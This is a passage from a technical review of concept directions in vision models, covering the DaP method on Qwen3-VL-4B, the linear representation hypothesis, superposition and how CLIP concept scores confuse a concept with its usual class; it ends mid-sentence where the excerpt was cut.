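De Senneville and colleagues tested DaP on Qwen3-VL-4B with photographs of objects that people had labelled with attributes. For each type of attribute, they fitted the methods on images of the four most common concepts. In the seen tests, the methods must identify the right one of these four, while the unseen tests use the remaining concepts, including 27 colours and 1,313 object names. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

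| Test | Method | Images per seen concept | Colour | Material | Shape | Activity | Object name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seen | Trained probe | 16 | 55.0 | 63.6 | 51.9 | 80.3 | 86.8 |
| Seen | Embedding lens | 0 | 51.7 | 64.5 | 41.3 | 53.3 | 61.4 |
| Seen | DaP | 1 | 69.3 | 73.5 | 63.3 | 82.0 | 77.6 |
| Seen | DaP | 16 | 72.5 | 78.9 | 65.5 | 84.9 | 78.7 |
| Seen | Full model | 0 | 90.0 | 89.5 | 74.2 | 90.2 | 82.3 |
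| Unseen | Embedding lens | 0 | 25.5 | 39.4 | 24.3 | 24.5 | 10.6 |
| Unseen | DaP | 16 | 51.2 | 65.8 | 53.9 | 42.3 | 24.3 |
| Unseen | Full model | 0 | 72.1 | 77.4 | 63.4 | 64.6 | 28.5 |

The trained probe needs a label for every image and has to learn from a few examples which property matters. With 16 photographs of blue things, object identity may stand out more than colour. In DaP, the question specifies the property, which explains why DaP has a large advantage over the probe on colours but none on object names. This comparison applies to small training sets, since a probe should improve with more labelled images.

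The linear approximation is 17.5 points less accurate than the full model on seen colours and 20.9 points less accurate on unseen colours. The embedding lens does worse on unseen colours than its score of 25.5 per cent suggests. It matched the model's answer on 25.9 per cent of objects, while always giving the colour the model named most often would have matched on 22.4 per cent. DaP matched on 54.9 per cent.

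De Senneville and colleagues argue that DaP should not be expected to beat the model, because it aims to reproduce the model's answers, including its mistakes. That doesn't fully explain DaP's result on seen object names, where the trained probe also agreed with the model more often than DaP did (on 81.5 per cent of objects, compared with 75.0 per cent). For the other four types, DaP agreed with the model more often than the probe did.

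The advantage on colours, materials and shapes also appeared in four other models with about 8 billion parameters each. Results on activities were less consistent. In Ministral 3 8B, DaP scored 46.0 per cent on activities, while the trained probe scored 69.5 per cent.

DaP doesn't need labels to compute the Jacobian, but the main experiment used them to choose the images. Choosing the same number of objects at random left accuracy on attribute types about the same, at 75.8 per cent for seen concepts and 55.0 per cent for unseen ones. Random images lowered accuracy on yes-or-no questions about 570 individual attributes from 73.7 to 66.7 per cent, so for a rare attribute it is better to include a few images that show it.

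### How well it steers

To change an object from one concept to another, DaP uses the difference between their directions:

δ = Jᵀ(w_target − w_source)

It adds a multiple of δ to every image token on the object. At a strength of 1, the added vector is as long as the object's average token. The table shows how often, in per cent, this made Qwen3-VL-4B name the target. The question was worded differently from the one used to compute the directions.

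| Method | Images per seen concept | Colour | Material | Shape | Activity | Object name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained probe | 256 | 57.0 | 50.7 | 42.8 | 44.2 | 5.0 |
| Embedding lens | 0 | 6.8 | 15.0 | 15.3 | 4.3 | 4.7 |
| DaP | 1 | 75.2 | 76.5 | 82.0 | 57.2 | 27.5 |
| DaP | 16 | 83.5 | 82.2 | 86.3 | 80.3 | 43.8 |
| DaP, unseen targets | 16 | 25.2 | 42.3 | 42.0 | 35.1 | 20.7 |

A method could read concepts well and still steer them poorly. The trained probe was best at reading object names but could hardly change them. DaP with one image per concept steered colours better than a probe with 256, but DaP's success rate fell from 83.5 to 25.2 per cent for unseen colours.

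DaP chooses the direction that most changes this model's answer to the fitting question, so high success on that question would be unsurprising, and other questions provide better evidence. Directions computed with English prompts changed the colour in 83.0 per cent of cases when the question was in Chinese, but success fell to 11.7 per cent for object names. Individual examples also showed an effect on indirect questions. In one, the researchers removed the direction for "blurry" from a taxi, and the model then described the taxi as stopped.

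To measure side effects, de Senneville and colleagues set each method's strength so that 40 per cent of its edits succeeded. With directions from yes-or-no questions, DaP changed the answer about an unrelated attribute in 2.6 per cent of cases and the object's name in 4.7 per cent, compared with 6.2 and 16.8 per cent for the trained probe. These edits were fairly weak, and the side effects could be larger at the strength used in the steering table.

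A direction that changes the answer efficiently may also differ from the way real images vary. De Senneville and colleagues used DaP to alter the pixels of a dress photograph too slightly for people to notice, and Ministral 3 3B then judged the dress to be in poor condition. This shows that the direction affects the model, but it may not match how visible damage changes the image tokens.

### Where the linear approximation fails

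A Jacobian captures only effects that are roughly proportional to a small change. Suppose the score for "purple" is the amount of red multiplied by the amount of blue. For a grey object with neither, adding a little of either colour alone has no effect, so the gradient is zero even though adding both would raise the score. Averaging over varied images helps only if some of them have a useful gradient.

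For some attributes, the full model is far more accurate than every linear method tested. Qwen3-VL-4B recognised "laughing" with 95.1 per cent accuracy, compared with 65.9 per cent for DaP. For "pale blue", the figures were 93.5 and 65.2 per cent. Nonlinearity is one possible explanation. Another, for "laughing", is that a laugh occupies only a few tokens on the face, so averaging over the whole person may hide it. A user could test the second explanation by marking only the face.

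Open questions also limit DaP to the first token of an answer. "Riding horse" and "riding bike" both begin with "riding", so they have the same direction. Qwen3-VL has no single token for "maroon" and starts it with "mar". Steering towards "maroon" never succeeded, and the model answered "brown" for 11 of 19 objects. A yes-or-no question such as "Is the man riding a horse?" avoids this problem because its direction is Jᵀ(w_yes − w_no), however many tokens the phrase has. Yes-or-no questions are also faster, taking 0.37 seconds per image on an older graphics processor, compared with 185 seconds for an open question.

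Even a single token can have two meanings. "Orange", for example, passes the gate for both colours and objects. When asked to name orange-coloured objects that were not oranges, DaP answered "orange" 20 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the full model.

The wording of the question affects the result. De Senneville and colleagues asked "What state is this in?" to find conditions such as "wet" or "open", but DaP returned answers such as "Hawaii" because the model treated "state" as a geographical term. The Jacobian also changes with the question. A Jacobian computed for one type of attribute worked above chance on all the others, but accuracy on activities and object names fell by up to 28 points. Some of this loss remained when the researchers used the same images and changed only the question. To find "striped", a user would therefore do better to compute a Jacobian with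 a question about patterns than to reuse one computed for colours.

The method also requires the object's location. Using all the image tokens instead of only the marked ones lowered accuracy on seen object names from 78.7 to 71.6 per cent, but made almost no difference for attribute types. However, the photographs were already cropped to the object with a 20 per cent margin, so little background remained. In an uncropped street scene, averaging all the tokens would mix the taxi with everything around it.

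## When a concept is one direction and when it is not

Most methods described so far return one vector per phrase, whether or not the model represents the concept that way. The usual justification is the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that neural networks represent concepts as directions in their latent spaces. The term spread after *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) used it. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) found 2 new papers with the term in 2022 and 447 in 2025.

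### Three claims in one hypothesis

The hypothesis combines three claims about a concept and an activation h:

- Reading: for some vector v and number b, v · h + b predicts how strongly the concept is present.
- Steering: adding a multiple of one vector u to h changes the output as if the concept itself had changed.
- Addition: the activation is a sum with one term per concept, h = h₀ + x₁u₁ + … + x_m u_m, where x_i is the strength of concept i in the input.

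A concept can be readable without being steerable, and even when all three claims hold, the best vector for reading it can differ from the best one for steering it. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) illustrates this with "cat" and "happy", and the same construction works for "striped" and "grassland". Suppose stripes add u = (1, 0) to the activation and grassland adds (0.8, 0.6). If u is also the reading vector, a photograph of grass without stripes scores 0.8 for stripes. If the reading vector is v = (1, −1.33) instead, the photograph scores 0, and stripes alone still score 1. But v is a poor steering vector, because scaling it to increase the stripes component by exactly 1 also reduces the grassland component by 0.8, whereas adding u leaves the grassland component unchanged.

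The two vectors also respond differently to a change of coordinates. If we double the first coordinate of every activation and halve the weights that later layers apply to it, the outputs stay the same, but the first coordinate of u doubles and that of v halves. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, conclude that using one vector for both purposes requires an extra assumption about how to measure lengths and angles. Park and colleagues, whose work Lee and colleagues review, found a measure under which the reading and steering vectors agree. Their proof covers only the activation just before the unembedding matrix, but experiments on language models usually find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers.

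A strong version of the hypothesis is that networks represent all their concepts as directions, and a weak version is that they represent some of them that way. Lee and colleagues list counterexamples to the strong version and point out that no counterexample can refute the weak one. They propose testing one concept at a time and specifying the model, layer and data. The exact definition of the concept matters too. In a language model trained on records of the board game Othello, linear probes distinguished black from white stones with only 62 to 75 per cent accuracy, but reached 99 per cent when distinguishing the current player's stones from the opponent's. A failed probe for "striped" might likewise mean that the model distinguishes something slightly different, such as fabric patterns from animal markings.

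### More concepts than dimensions

A space of d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles to each other. People can name far more than 4,096 visual concepts, so a model with 4,096 dimensions that gives each concept a direction must let some directions overlap. Elhage and colleagues call this superposition. It is possible because the number of directions that are nearly at right angles grows exponentially with d.

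Overlap affects every reading. If concepts add up, the reading for concept i is

v_i · h = x_i (v_i · u_i) + Σ x_j (v_i · u_j)

apart from a constant, where the sum runs over all the other concepts. Each of them contributes in proportion to its own strength and its overlap with v_i. This contribution is called interference. For random directions in 4,096 dimensions, each overlap has a standard deviation of 0.016. If 20 other concepts are present with strength 1, their contributions partly cancel and the total has a standard deviation of about 0.07. In 1,152 dimensions, it is 0.13. Related concepts can do more damage, because their directions may be far closer together than random ones.

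Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to store five features in two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were usually present, the network kept only the two most important. When each was absent 80 per cent of the time, it stored four of them as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it stored all five as the corners of a pentagon. Neighbouring corners are 72 degrees apart, so each feature adds 0.31 to its neighbours' readings and subtracts 0.81 from the other two. The network's ReLU can remove the negative values, but they remain when a feature is read with a plain dot product.

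Suppose two features share one dimension, h = x₁ − x₂, where the strengths x₁ and x₂ are non-negative and independent, with equal variance. The best linear reading of x₁ explains only half its variance, because x₂ contributes the other half of the variance in h. ReLU(h) gives x₁ exactly unless both features are present at once. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that its accuracy therefore approaches 100 per cent as the features become rarer. A linear reading of a concept can thus be poor even when the network itself recovers the concept well.

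Garg and colleagues worked out how many dimensions a layer needs if every reading must stay within a fixed error whenever at most k of m concepts are present. For linear readings, a width proportional to k² log m is enough, and no design can manage with much less. For nonlinear readings, a width proportional to k log(m/k) is enough. Doubling the number of concepts present at once roughly quadruples the width that linear reading needs, while the total number of concepts enters only through its logarithm. Crowded street scenes should therefore be harder to read than photographs of single objects. These widths guarantee the error limit even for the worst combination of concepts, so typical errors can be much smaller.

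### Why recombining concepts favours right angles

A model should recognise stripes on a teapot even if no striped teapot occurred in training. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, argue that this ability restricts how embeddings can be arranged. They describe each image by its values for k concepts, such as striped or plain and large or small, and train one linear classifier per concept on a subset of the combinations. They make three demands:

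- Divisibility: the classifiers can produce every combination of answers.
- Transferability: classifiers trained on any permitted subset are correct on all the combinations, including unseen ones.
- Stability: the probabilities they give don't depend on which permitted subset they learned from.

The proof assumes concepts with two values each and classifiers trained by gradient descent on the logistic loss. Its main steps are as follows:

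1. Take an anchor image and, for each concept, one further image that differs from it only in that concept. Among these images, a single one differs from the rest in whether it is striped.
2. Gradient descent approaches the classifier whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest examples on both sides. The odd one out is the only example on its side, so it must be one of those nearest examples.
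3. Stability requires the same classifier for every anchor. Every image is the odd one out for some anchor, so all images lie equally far from the boundary. On a suitable scale, each striped image scores exactly 1 and each plain one exactly −1, whatever else they show.
4. The classifier's vector w lies along the shortest line from the odd one out to the weighted averages of the other images. Comparing two anchors shows that this line ends at the image that differs only in its stripes. Turning plain into striped therefore always adds the same vector, 2w/‖w‖².
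5. This change doesn't alter the scores for the other concepts, so the added vector is at right angles to theirs.

With two concepts, the four embeddings must form a rectangle. If they formed a slanted parallelogram, adding stripes would still shift the embedding by the same vector for either value of the other concept, but the widest-margin classifier could depend on which of the four embeddings were in the training set.

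The argument assumes that concepts are linearly readable and derives that their components add and lie at right angles, so it is not evidence that a model's concepts are linearly readable. Uselis and colleagues also acknowledge that stability is a demanding condition, and real classifiers meet it only approximately. The proof assumes that classifiers are retrained on top of a fixed encoder, whereas CLIP's developers trained its encoders once on one dataset.

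The result does not rule out superposition, even though k directions at right angles need at least k dimensions. Uselis and colleagues require every combination of values to be readable, while superposition relies on most concepts being absent from any one image. A model could keep common attributes such as colour and size nearly at right angles and still fit thousands of rarer concepts into overlapping directions.

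Uselis and colleagues tested how close real models come to this ideal, using CLIP, SigLIP and DINO models and image sets that systematically vary properties such as shape, colour and position. They averaged the embeddings of all images with a given value, such as "square", and approximated each embedding by adding one such average per concept. They first removed information unrelated to the tested concepts and rescaled the space so that a few dominant directions would not determine the result. The sums explained 40 to 60 per cent of the variance, against 12 to 42 per cent for a random baseline. Vectors from different concepts had an average cosine of 0.09 to 0.12, compared with 0.32 in an encoder with random weights. Training therefore brings these models closer to the ideal, but the sums still leave roughly half the variance unexplained.

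Models with a better fit also classified unseen combinations more accurately. This correlation supports the theory, but a generally better encoder could improve both fit and accuracy without one causing the other.

Stein, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Compositionality in Concept Learning*, found a similar pattern in CLIP. On rendered images of single objects, the average vectors for colours were roughly at right angles to those for shapes, but the vectors for red and blue were not at right angles to each other. A linear model could predict combinations such as "red sphere" almost perfectly from the two separate scores. On photographs of birds, its average precision fell to 0.81. Vectors found without labels did worse still. For example, principal component analysis produced one vector that picked out white birds and another that picked out small birds, but their sum didn't pick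 out small white birds. Testing "striped" and "shirt" separately therefore doesn't show that adding their vectors will find striped shirts.

### A concept that no direction can detect

Even the best linear readout fails for some concepts. Suppose the concept is "unusual size", and images of very large objects lie at (2, 0), very small ones at (−2, 0) and ordinary ones at (0, 0). If the examples of the concept include equal numbers of large and small objects, their mean is (0, 0), the same as for ordinary objects, so the difference of means is zero.

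No linear probe can separate the unusual images from the ordinary ones. To classify the unusual images at (2, 0) and (−2, 0) correctly, a probe would need v · (2, 0) + b > 0 and v · (−2, 0) + b > 0. Adding the two conditions gives b > 0, so the probe would also classify the ordinary images at (0, 0) as unusual. The concept is still easy to detect from distance to the origin, which is 2 for every unusual image and 0 for every ordinary one.

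The failure is harder to notice with unbalanced examples. If three quarters of the unusual objects are large, their mean is (1, 0), and the difference of means looks like a usable concept direction. On test images with the same proportions, it ranks an unusual image above an ordinary one 75 per cent of the time. But the vector detects large size, so it scores very small objects lower than ordinary ones. Scoring the large and small examples separately would reveal the problem.

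A text embedding for "an object of unusual size" has the same limit, since its dot product with these images is also linear. One solution is to encode "a very large object" and "a very small object" separately and take the higher of the two scores. A network can do something similar, because ReLU(h₁) + ReLU(−h₁) is the distance from zero along the first axis. If the next layer computes this sum, "unusual size" becomes a direction there. Failing to find a direction for a concept at one layer is therefore only weak evidence that later layers lack one.

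A concept can also be readable but have no fixed steering vector. Lee and colleagues cite studies that found that some language models represent the days of the week as points on a circle. A straight line can separate any one day from the other six, so each day has a good reading vector. But if the days are evenly spaced, the shifts from Monday to Tuesday and from Thursday to Friday point 154 degrees apart, so no single vector can shift every day to the next.

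### Regions, cones and mixtures

Concept activation regions can represent "unusual size" because they allow separate clusters. To measure how densely examples surround a point h, Crabbé and van der Schaar use a kernel, a function κ that is large when two activations are close together:

ρ(h) = average of κ(h, examples with the concept) − average of κ(h, examples without it)

With κ = exp(−distance²) and equal numbers of large and small objects, ρ is 0.48 at both (2, 0) and (−2, 0), and −0.98 at the origin, so its sign classifies all three groups correctly. With a wider kernel, exp(−distance²/100), ρ is about −0.03 at the two outer points, so the region misses every unusual image. Crabbé and van der Schaar train a support vector classifier, which keeps only the most informative examples, to avoid comparing each new activation with all of them.

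If the kernel depends only on distance, rotating the whole latent space doesn't change the classification. The main drawback is that defining a region requires example activations, so a phrase alone is not enough. The region-based replacement for the TCAV score is the share of a class's images whose activations fall inside the region. This measures how often zebras and stripes occur together, but unlike TCAV's derivative, it doesn't measure whether the score for "zebra" responds to a change in stripes.

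Steering can follow the slope of ρ, but the slope has to be recomputed at each step. In the size example, following the slope pushes a slightly large object towards very large and a slightly small one towards very small. An ordinary object doesn't move, because the slope is zero at the origin.

*A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (Rocchi, Fel and Franchi, 2025) uses a different kind of region, the concept cone, which contains every weighted sum of a dictionary's directions where the weights are zero or more. For the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), the cone is the upper right quarter of the plane, so it contains (0.6, 0.8) but not (−0.6, 0.8). Because one cone describes a whole dictionary, it is a way to compare sets of concepts rather than to detect a single concept.

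Rocchi and colleagues use cones to check sparse autoencoders against concepts that people have labelled. If the autoencoder has split "striped" into one feature for fabric and another for animals, neither may match the labelled direction, but a weighted sum of both can. That sum is also a single vector, so steering remains simple. However, the cone of a large dictionary can contain almost any direction. In d dimensions, the cone of just d + 1 suitably placed directions fills the whole space. Rocchi and colleagues therefore also test whether a few features are enough. Cones don't help with "unusual size" either, because any cone that contains both (2, 0) and (−2, 0) also contains the points between them.

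Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, propose that image tokens are sums of mixtures, with one mixture for each type of attribute. A token might be mostly "rabbit" among animals, "brown" among colours and "fluffy" among textures. The colour part, for instance, is

λ₁p₁ + λ₂p₂ + …

where each p is a reference point for one colour and the weights λ are at least zero and add up to 1. Each attention head also produces a weighted average whose weights add up to 1, and the outputs of the heads then add up, so the architecture can naturally produce such sums.

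Fel and colleagues based the idea on DINOv2, which they first analysed with a sparse autoencoder of 32,000 features. Eight features per token explained over 88 per cent of the variance, which fits the linear hypothesis well. But many directions were closer together than that hypothesis predicts, and each image's tokens formed a connected, low-dimensional set. Mixtures could produce these patterns, but so could other kinds of curved or clustered structure.

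When a concept is a mixture of reference points, steering has a limit that it doesn't have when the concept is a direction. Suppose a token's colour is 70 per cent brown and 30 per cent white. Adding 0.3 times the vector from white to brown makes it fully brown. Adding the whole vector gives weights of 1.7 for brown and −0.7 for white, which no real token would have. A token that is 20 per cent brown needs 0.8 times the vector, so the right strength depends on the starting colour. To choose the strength, a user must estimate the reference points, which are ambiguous because adding a constant vector to every colour point and subtracting it from every texture point leaves every sum of colour and texture unchanged.

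### Negation and binding

Negation is more of a problem for the text encoder than for a linear readout. If a threshold on v · h separates striped from plain images, reversing the sign of both v and the threshold detects the plain ones. The embedding of "not striped" may fail to detect them, because Bhalla and colleagues found that CLIP gives a word and its negation similar vectors. Encoding "striped" and reversing the score is therefore safer than encoding the negated phrase. For "striped but not a zebra", one can score "striped" and "zebra" separately and require a high score for the first and a low score for the second.

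Steering towards the absence of a concept is less straightforward. Subtracting a fixed amount of "striped" from a plain image pushes its "striped" reading below that of any real plain image. In Elhage and colleagues' toy networks, where some pairs of features had opposite directions, removing too much of one feature would look like adding the other. Setting the reading to its average for plain images avoids this, because it removes only the stripes that are there. A model may also represent absence with separate features. In DINOv2, Fel and colleagues found features that respond everywhere in an image except on a particular kind of object, and classification relied on them. A search limited to the object's own patches would miss these features.

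The other difficult case is binding, or which attribute belongs to which object. If an embedding is a sum of concept vectors, a red cube beside a blue sphere gives

u_red + u_cube + u_blue + u_sphere

and a blue cube beside a red sphere gives exactly the same sum. The additive structure that helps a model recognise new combinations also removes the information about which colour goes with which shape. Uselis and colleagues say that their description of images leaves out binding and spatial relations. In their opening example, the query "a photo of a person" should succeed for both a cat on a person and a person on a cat, but it doesn't have to tell them apart.

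Giving each colour-shape pair its own direction would preserve the binding, but ten colours and ten shapes would then need 100 directions instead of 20, and a direction for "red cube" would not help with an unfamiliar red object. Image tokens keep information about location, so a user can combine separate colour and shape directions instead. To find a red cube, the user takes the lower of the "red" and "cube" scores at each patch and picks the patch where this value is highest. This binds the colour to the shape because both scores must be high at the same patch. It can still fail where objects overlap, or where attention has moved information about one object into another's tokens.

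### The case for keeping directions

Defending the use of directions doesn't require the strong hypothesis that all representations are linear. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025) accepts that some are not, and bases its methods on the many abstract concepts that are approximately linear. Elhage and colleagues expect linear representations to be common because most of a network's computation consists of linear operations. A later neuron can therefore pick out a direction in one step, while picking out a curved region usually takes several. They suspect that nonlinear representations are inefficient for networks, although their evidence comes mainly from existing examples and toy models.

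Directions also take little computation to read. Reading one from a 4,096-dimensional activation takes 4,096 multiplications, while a kernel classifier that stores 100 examples takes about a hundred times as many. Where one direction fails, two or three may be enough, as with "very large" and "very small".

The strongest argument for treating a concept as one direction is that this claim is easier to disprove than a claim about a more complex representation. Some researchers have used only linear probes so that the probe can't construct the concept itself. If a linear probe works on new images, the model has already largely separated the concept.

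This argument supports trying a direction first, but not assuming it will work. Lee and colleagues object to studies that use success with one concept or layer to justify linear methods for another. A user with a few hundred labelled images can train a linear and a curved classifier on the same examples and compare them on new ones. If the curved one is clearly better, the concept may consist of several groups, and scoring each group separately should show which ones the direction misses. If the two do equally well, using a region gives up the fixed steering vector without improving detection.

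## Whether the direction responds to the concept or to what accompanies it

Photographs of wings are mostly photographs of birds, so a direction that only detects birds can score well on a test for wings. Suppose a test set contains 100 photographs of birds, 90 of them with visible wings, and 100 photographs with neither birds nor wings, and a direction gives every bird the same high score and everything else a low one. Each photograph with visible wings then outranks the 100 photographs without birds and ties with the 10 photographs of birds whose wings are hidden. Counting ties as half, the AUROC is 105/110, or 0.95, even though the direction gives birds the same score whether or not their wings are visible. Testing on new photographs would not reveal the problem if wings and birds occur together in those too.

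### Holding the class fixed

One can remove the class as a clue by comparing photographs of the same class, some with the concept visible and some without. In the example, the AUROC among the birds alone is 0.5, the same as guessing.

We can model the score as a constant, plus A if the image shows the class that usually comes with the concept (such as birds for the concept "wings"), plus B if the concept is visible. Comparing birds that have visible wings with random photographs measures A + B. Comparing birds with and without visible wings measures B, and comparing birds without visible wings with other classes measures A.

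*Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kazmierczak, Azzolin et al., 2025) ran this test on CLIP. A concept bottleneck model is a classifier that first scores an image for a list of named concepts, then predicts the class from those scores alone. Many recent ones use CLIP's similarity scores instead of human labels. If the score for "wings" only reflects that the photograph shows a bird, explaining the prediction "bird" by the presence of wings is circular.

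The test used photographs of birds (CUB), monuments (MonumAI) and everyday objects (ImageNet). For each dataset, the researchers chose nine or ten combinations of a class, a concept typical of it and a second class without the concept. Two examples are herring gulls, black wingtips and worm-eating warblers, and Gothic buildings, pointed arches and Hispanic-Muslim buildings. They drew random images for each group, averaged the CLIP scores and repeated this ten times. The failure rate is how often, within the class that typically has the concept, images without it had a higher average score than images with it.

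| Dataset | Usual class, concept visible | Usual class, concept not visible | Other class | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonumAI | 18.16 | 18.09 | 16.71 | 40% |
| CUB | 15.58 | 15.61 | 12.73 | 50% |
| ImageNet | 19.35 | 19.18 | 14.82 | 40% |

The scores appear to be cosines multiplied by 100. On ImageNet, A is 4.36 and B is 0.17. On MonumAI, A is 1.38 and B is 0.07, and on CUB, B is slightly negative. On all three datasets, at least 95 per cent of the difference between the first and third columns comes from the class. The failure rates are close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

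Three features of the test make the exact size of B uncertain. Kazmierczak and colleagues point out that the images without the concept include more close-ups, which tend to raise CLIP scores and could hide a small positive effect. An automatic detector produced the CUB labels, and its errors put some images in the wrong group. If a fifth of the labels in each group were wrong, the measured difference would be only 60 per cent of the true one. The test also has few combinations, and its ten repetitions reuse the same classes and concepts, so the standard error of a failure rate could be as high as 16 points. A failure rate of 40 per cent is therefore not reliably better than guessing.

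The results show that a high CLIP score for a part is poor evidence that the part is visible. But many of the concepts were small or specialised, such as the ink cartridge of a fountain pen, so the results may not apply to a prominent attribute such as "striped".

### Giving more weight to some attention heads

Kazmierczak and colleagues propose a correction called CHILI, which builds on the method by which Gandelsman and colleagues split a CLIP score into one term per attention head and image patch. It has these steps:

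1. Arrange each head's patch terms as a map and replace each value with the median of its three-by-three neighbourhood. This removes isolated spikes, because vision transformers often store information about the whole image in a few tokens whose position means nothing.
2. Mark the patches with above-average values and compare them with an outline of the concept. The overlap, called IoU, is the area inside both divided by the area inside either.
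3. Give the head the weight w, the average of 1 − exp(−α × IoU) over many images, where α is a constant.
4. Multiply each head's map by its weight and add up all the maps to get a new score.

The method gives a weight of zero to any head whose marked patches never overlap the concept. It leaves CLIP unchanged but needs a set of example images with the concepts outlined, so a phrase alone is no longer enough.

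The table shows the AUROC for distinguishing images that contain the concept from images of the same class that don't. Locate-then-correct is an earlier method for finding the attention heads responsible for misleading associations.

| Score | MonumAI | ImageNet | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP score | 0.550 | 0.495 | 0.485 |
| Locate-then-correct | 0.555 | 0.566 | 0.532 |
| CHILI | 0.587 | 0.596 | 0.533 |

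CHILI does best on all three datasets, but its highest AUROC is only 0.596. One reason may be that the method reduces or keeps each head as a whole, so a head with a high weight still contributes patches that don't show the concept. Each head also has the same weight for every concept. A head that outlines whole birds can therefore get a fairly high weight, although its output doesn't show whether the wings are visible. Kazmierczak and colleagues add that their method assumes each head has a single role.

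CHILI also locates objects and parts slightly better, raising the average overlap between the maps and the true outlines from 57.1 to 60.2 per cent for whole objects and from 46.2 to 47.7 per cent for parts. But locating a visible part is a different task from deciding whether the part is visible. A map for "tail" could highlight the rear of every bird, even when the tail is hidden.

In concept bottleneck models, replacing the CLIP score with the CHILI score lowered classification accuracy by 0.15 to 0.75 percentage points, even though the CLIP score was close to useless for detecting parts within a class. A score that is merely associated with a class still helps to predict it, so good classification is not evidence that concept scores measure the concepts they are labelled with.

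### When the activation falls on the object

*Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* (Ozdemir, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) reports more favourable evidence. Its method, EZPC, starts with the text embeddings of several thousand concept phrases and adjusts them so that the concept scores reproduce CLIP's class predictions. A penalty keeps each adjusted vector close to its original embedding.

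To see where in an image the vectors respond, the researchers compared them with the features of separate image patches. They used CUB photographs of indigo buntings, for which outlines of the birds are available. For "a blue-gray body", 50.7 per cent of the activation fell inside the outline, compared with 3.1 per cent for "a red face". Pointing accuracy, normally how often the strongest activation falls on the object, was 96.7 per cent for the first phrase and 1.7 per cent for the second.

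This is good evidence that the "blue-gray body" vector responds to the bird and not just to the branches around it. But it covers only one of CUB's 200 species and one pair of phrases. The pointing figures match counts of 58 and 1 out of 60 photographs. The outline also covers the whole bird, so a direction that only detected indigo buntings would score well too.

Using "a red face" as the control makes the test easier to pass. A red face is neither visible in the photographs nor typical of the species, so a direction would give it a low score whether it was based on visible features or on class association. A concept that is typical of the species but absent from the photographs would distinguish the two, because only a direction based on class association would give it a high score. Photographs of female indigo buntings, which are mostly brown, would provide such a control for "a blue-gray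 body".

The results are compatible with those of Kazmierczak and colleagues, because activation can fall mainly on the bird even if the total score barely depends on which parts of the bird are visible.

In other examples from Ozdemir and colleagues, concepts may rank highly because they are associated with the predicted class. The ten highest-ranked concepts for a picture of the sea included a hammock and a paddleboard, neither of which was visible. EZPC ranks concepts by multiplying the image's score for each concept by the score of the predicted class name, so a concept closely related to the word "sea" can rank highly even if its score for the image is moderate. Ranking images by the image score alone avoids this problem. The top nine images for "large wings" under that ranking were all of birds, but a direction for birds could equally produce the same result.

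Ozdemir and colleagues also varied how strongly EZPC had to reproduce CLIP's predictions. Making this requirement a hundred times stronger raised accuracy on one set of familiar classes from 69.9 to 70.6 per cent, but it also brought unrelated concepts into the highest-ranked ones.

### Concepts that occur together in the training data

With real photographs, it is hard to know which concepts a model relies on. Nicolson and colleagues therefore created Elements, a set of artificial images that each contain four objects with a chosen colour, shape and texture. They trained small convolutional networks to recognise classes such as "striped triangles", using three versions of the data:

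- In the first, all combinations of colour, shape and texture were equally common.
- In the second, only triangles could be red, but triangles could also have other colours.
- In the third, all triangles were red and all red objects were triangles.

They then fitted CAVs from example images. For "red", the positive examples contained only red objects, and the comparison images were random. In the first version, the cosine between the vectors for "red" and "triangle" was not positive. It was slightly positive in the second version, and in the third it was nearly as high as the cosine between two vectors fitted for the same concept.

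Nothing in the third version distinguishes the two concepts, so no method can separate them using only images of that kind. Images from outside the training data, such as red squares, could show which concept the direction responds to. Superposition did not cause this overlap, since the network had more than enough dimensions for the few concepts involved.

The overlap can mislead a TCAV test. In the first version, only "striped" and "triangle" had high TCAV scores for the class "striped triangles". In the second, "red" had a high score too. But the network recognised all 2,374 test images that contained striped triangles, so it probably didn't use redness as a clue.

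Suppose, for example, that the class score rises along the "triangle" direction t and doesn't depend on colour, and that the fitted vector for "red" is r + 0.2t, where r is at right angles to t. Moving along this vector raises the class score by only a fifth as much as moving along t. But the TCAV score depends only on whether the effect is positive, so both vectors get the maximum score of 1.

The vectors for red, green and blue also had negative cosines with each other. Nicolson and colleagues interpret this to mean that the network represents an object as having only one colour, so "red" also means "not green" and "not blue". Part of the effect may come from the fitting method. The mean activation of random images contains all n colours in equal amounts. If the n colour means are equally far apart, subtracting this overall mean from each gives vectors with a pairwise cosine of −1/(n −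 1), which is −0.5 for three colours and −0.2 for six. The cosines were indeed closer to zero in a version of Elements with six colours.

In ImageNet models, some associations came from the example images. The vector for "sidewalk" was most similar to those for "bicycle", "road" and "hedge", and many of the example hedges stood beside a road or path. Better examples could remove this kind of association, but not one that the model learned in training.

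Nicolson and colleagues recommend computing the cosines between vectors for related concepts, checking whether they match expectations, and remembering that a high TCAV score may come from an associated concept. For text directions, a user can start by comparing the centred embeddings of "wings" and "bird". A high cosine is a sign that the "wings" direction may also respond to birds. Even if the cosine is low, the test with the class held fixed is still needed, because the image embeddings may link the two concepts.

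### What the comparison images contribute

A fitted direction depends as much on the images without the concept as on the images with it. Nicolson and colleagues fitted vectors for clinical signs in a network trained to recognise melanoma, a skin cancer, using 70 images per concept. The classifiers were only 50 to 65 per cent accurate when the comparison images were random. Accuracy was 60 to 75 per cent when experts had labelled the comparison images as lacking the sign.

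But the more accurate vectors, computed using comparison images without the sign, were oddly most similar when their concepts had opposite meanings. The vector for "regular vascular structures" had a cosine of 0.11 with the vector for "irregular vascular structures" and a zero or negative cosine with all the others. This pattern disappeared when the researchers used random comparison images.

The difference of means shows why this can happen:

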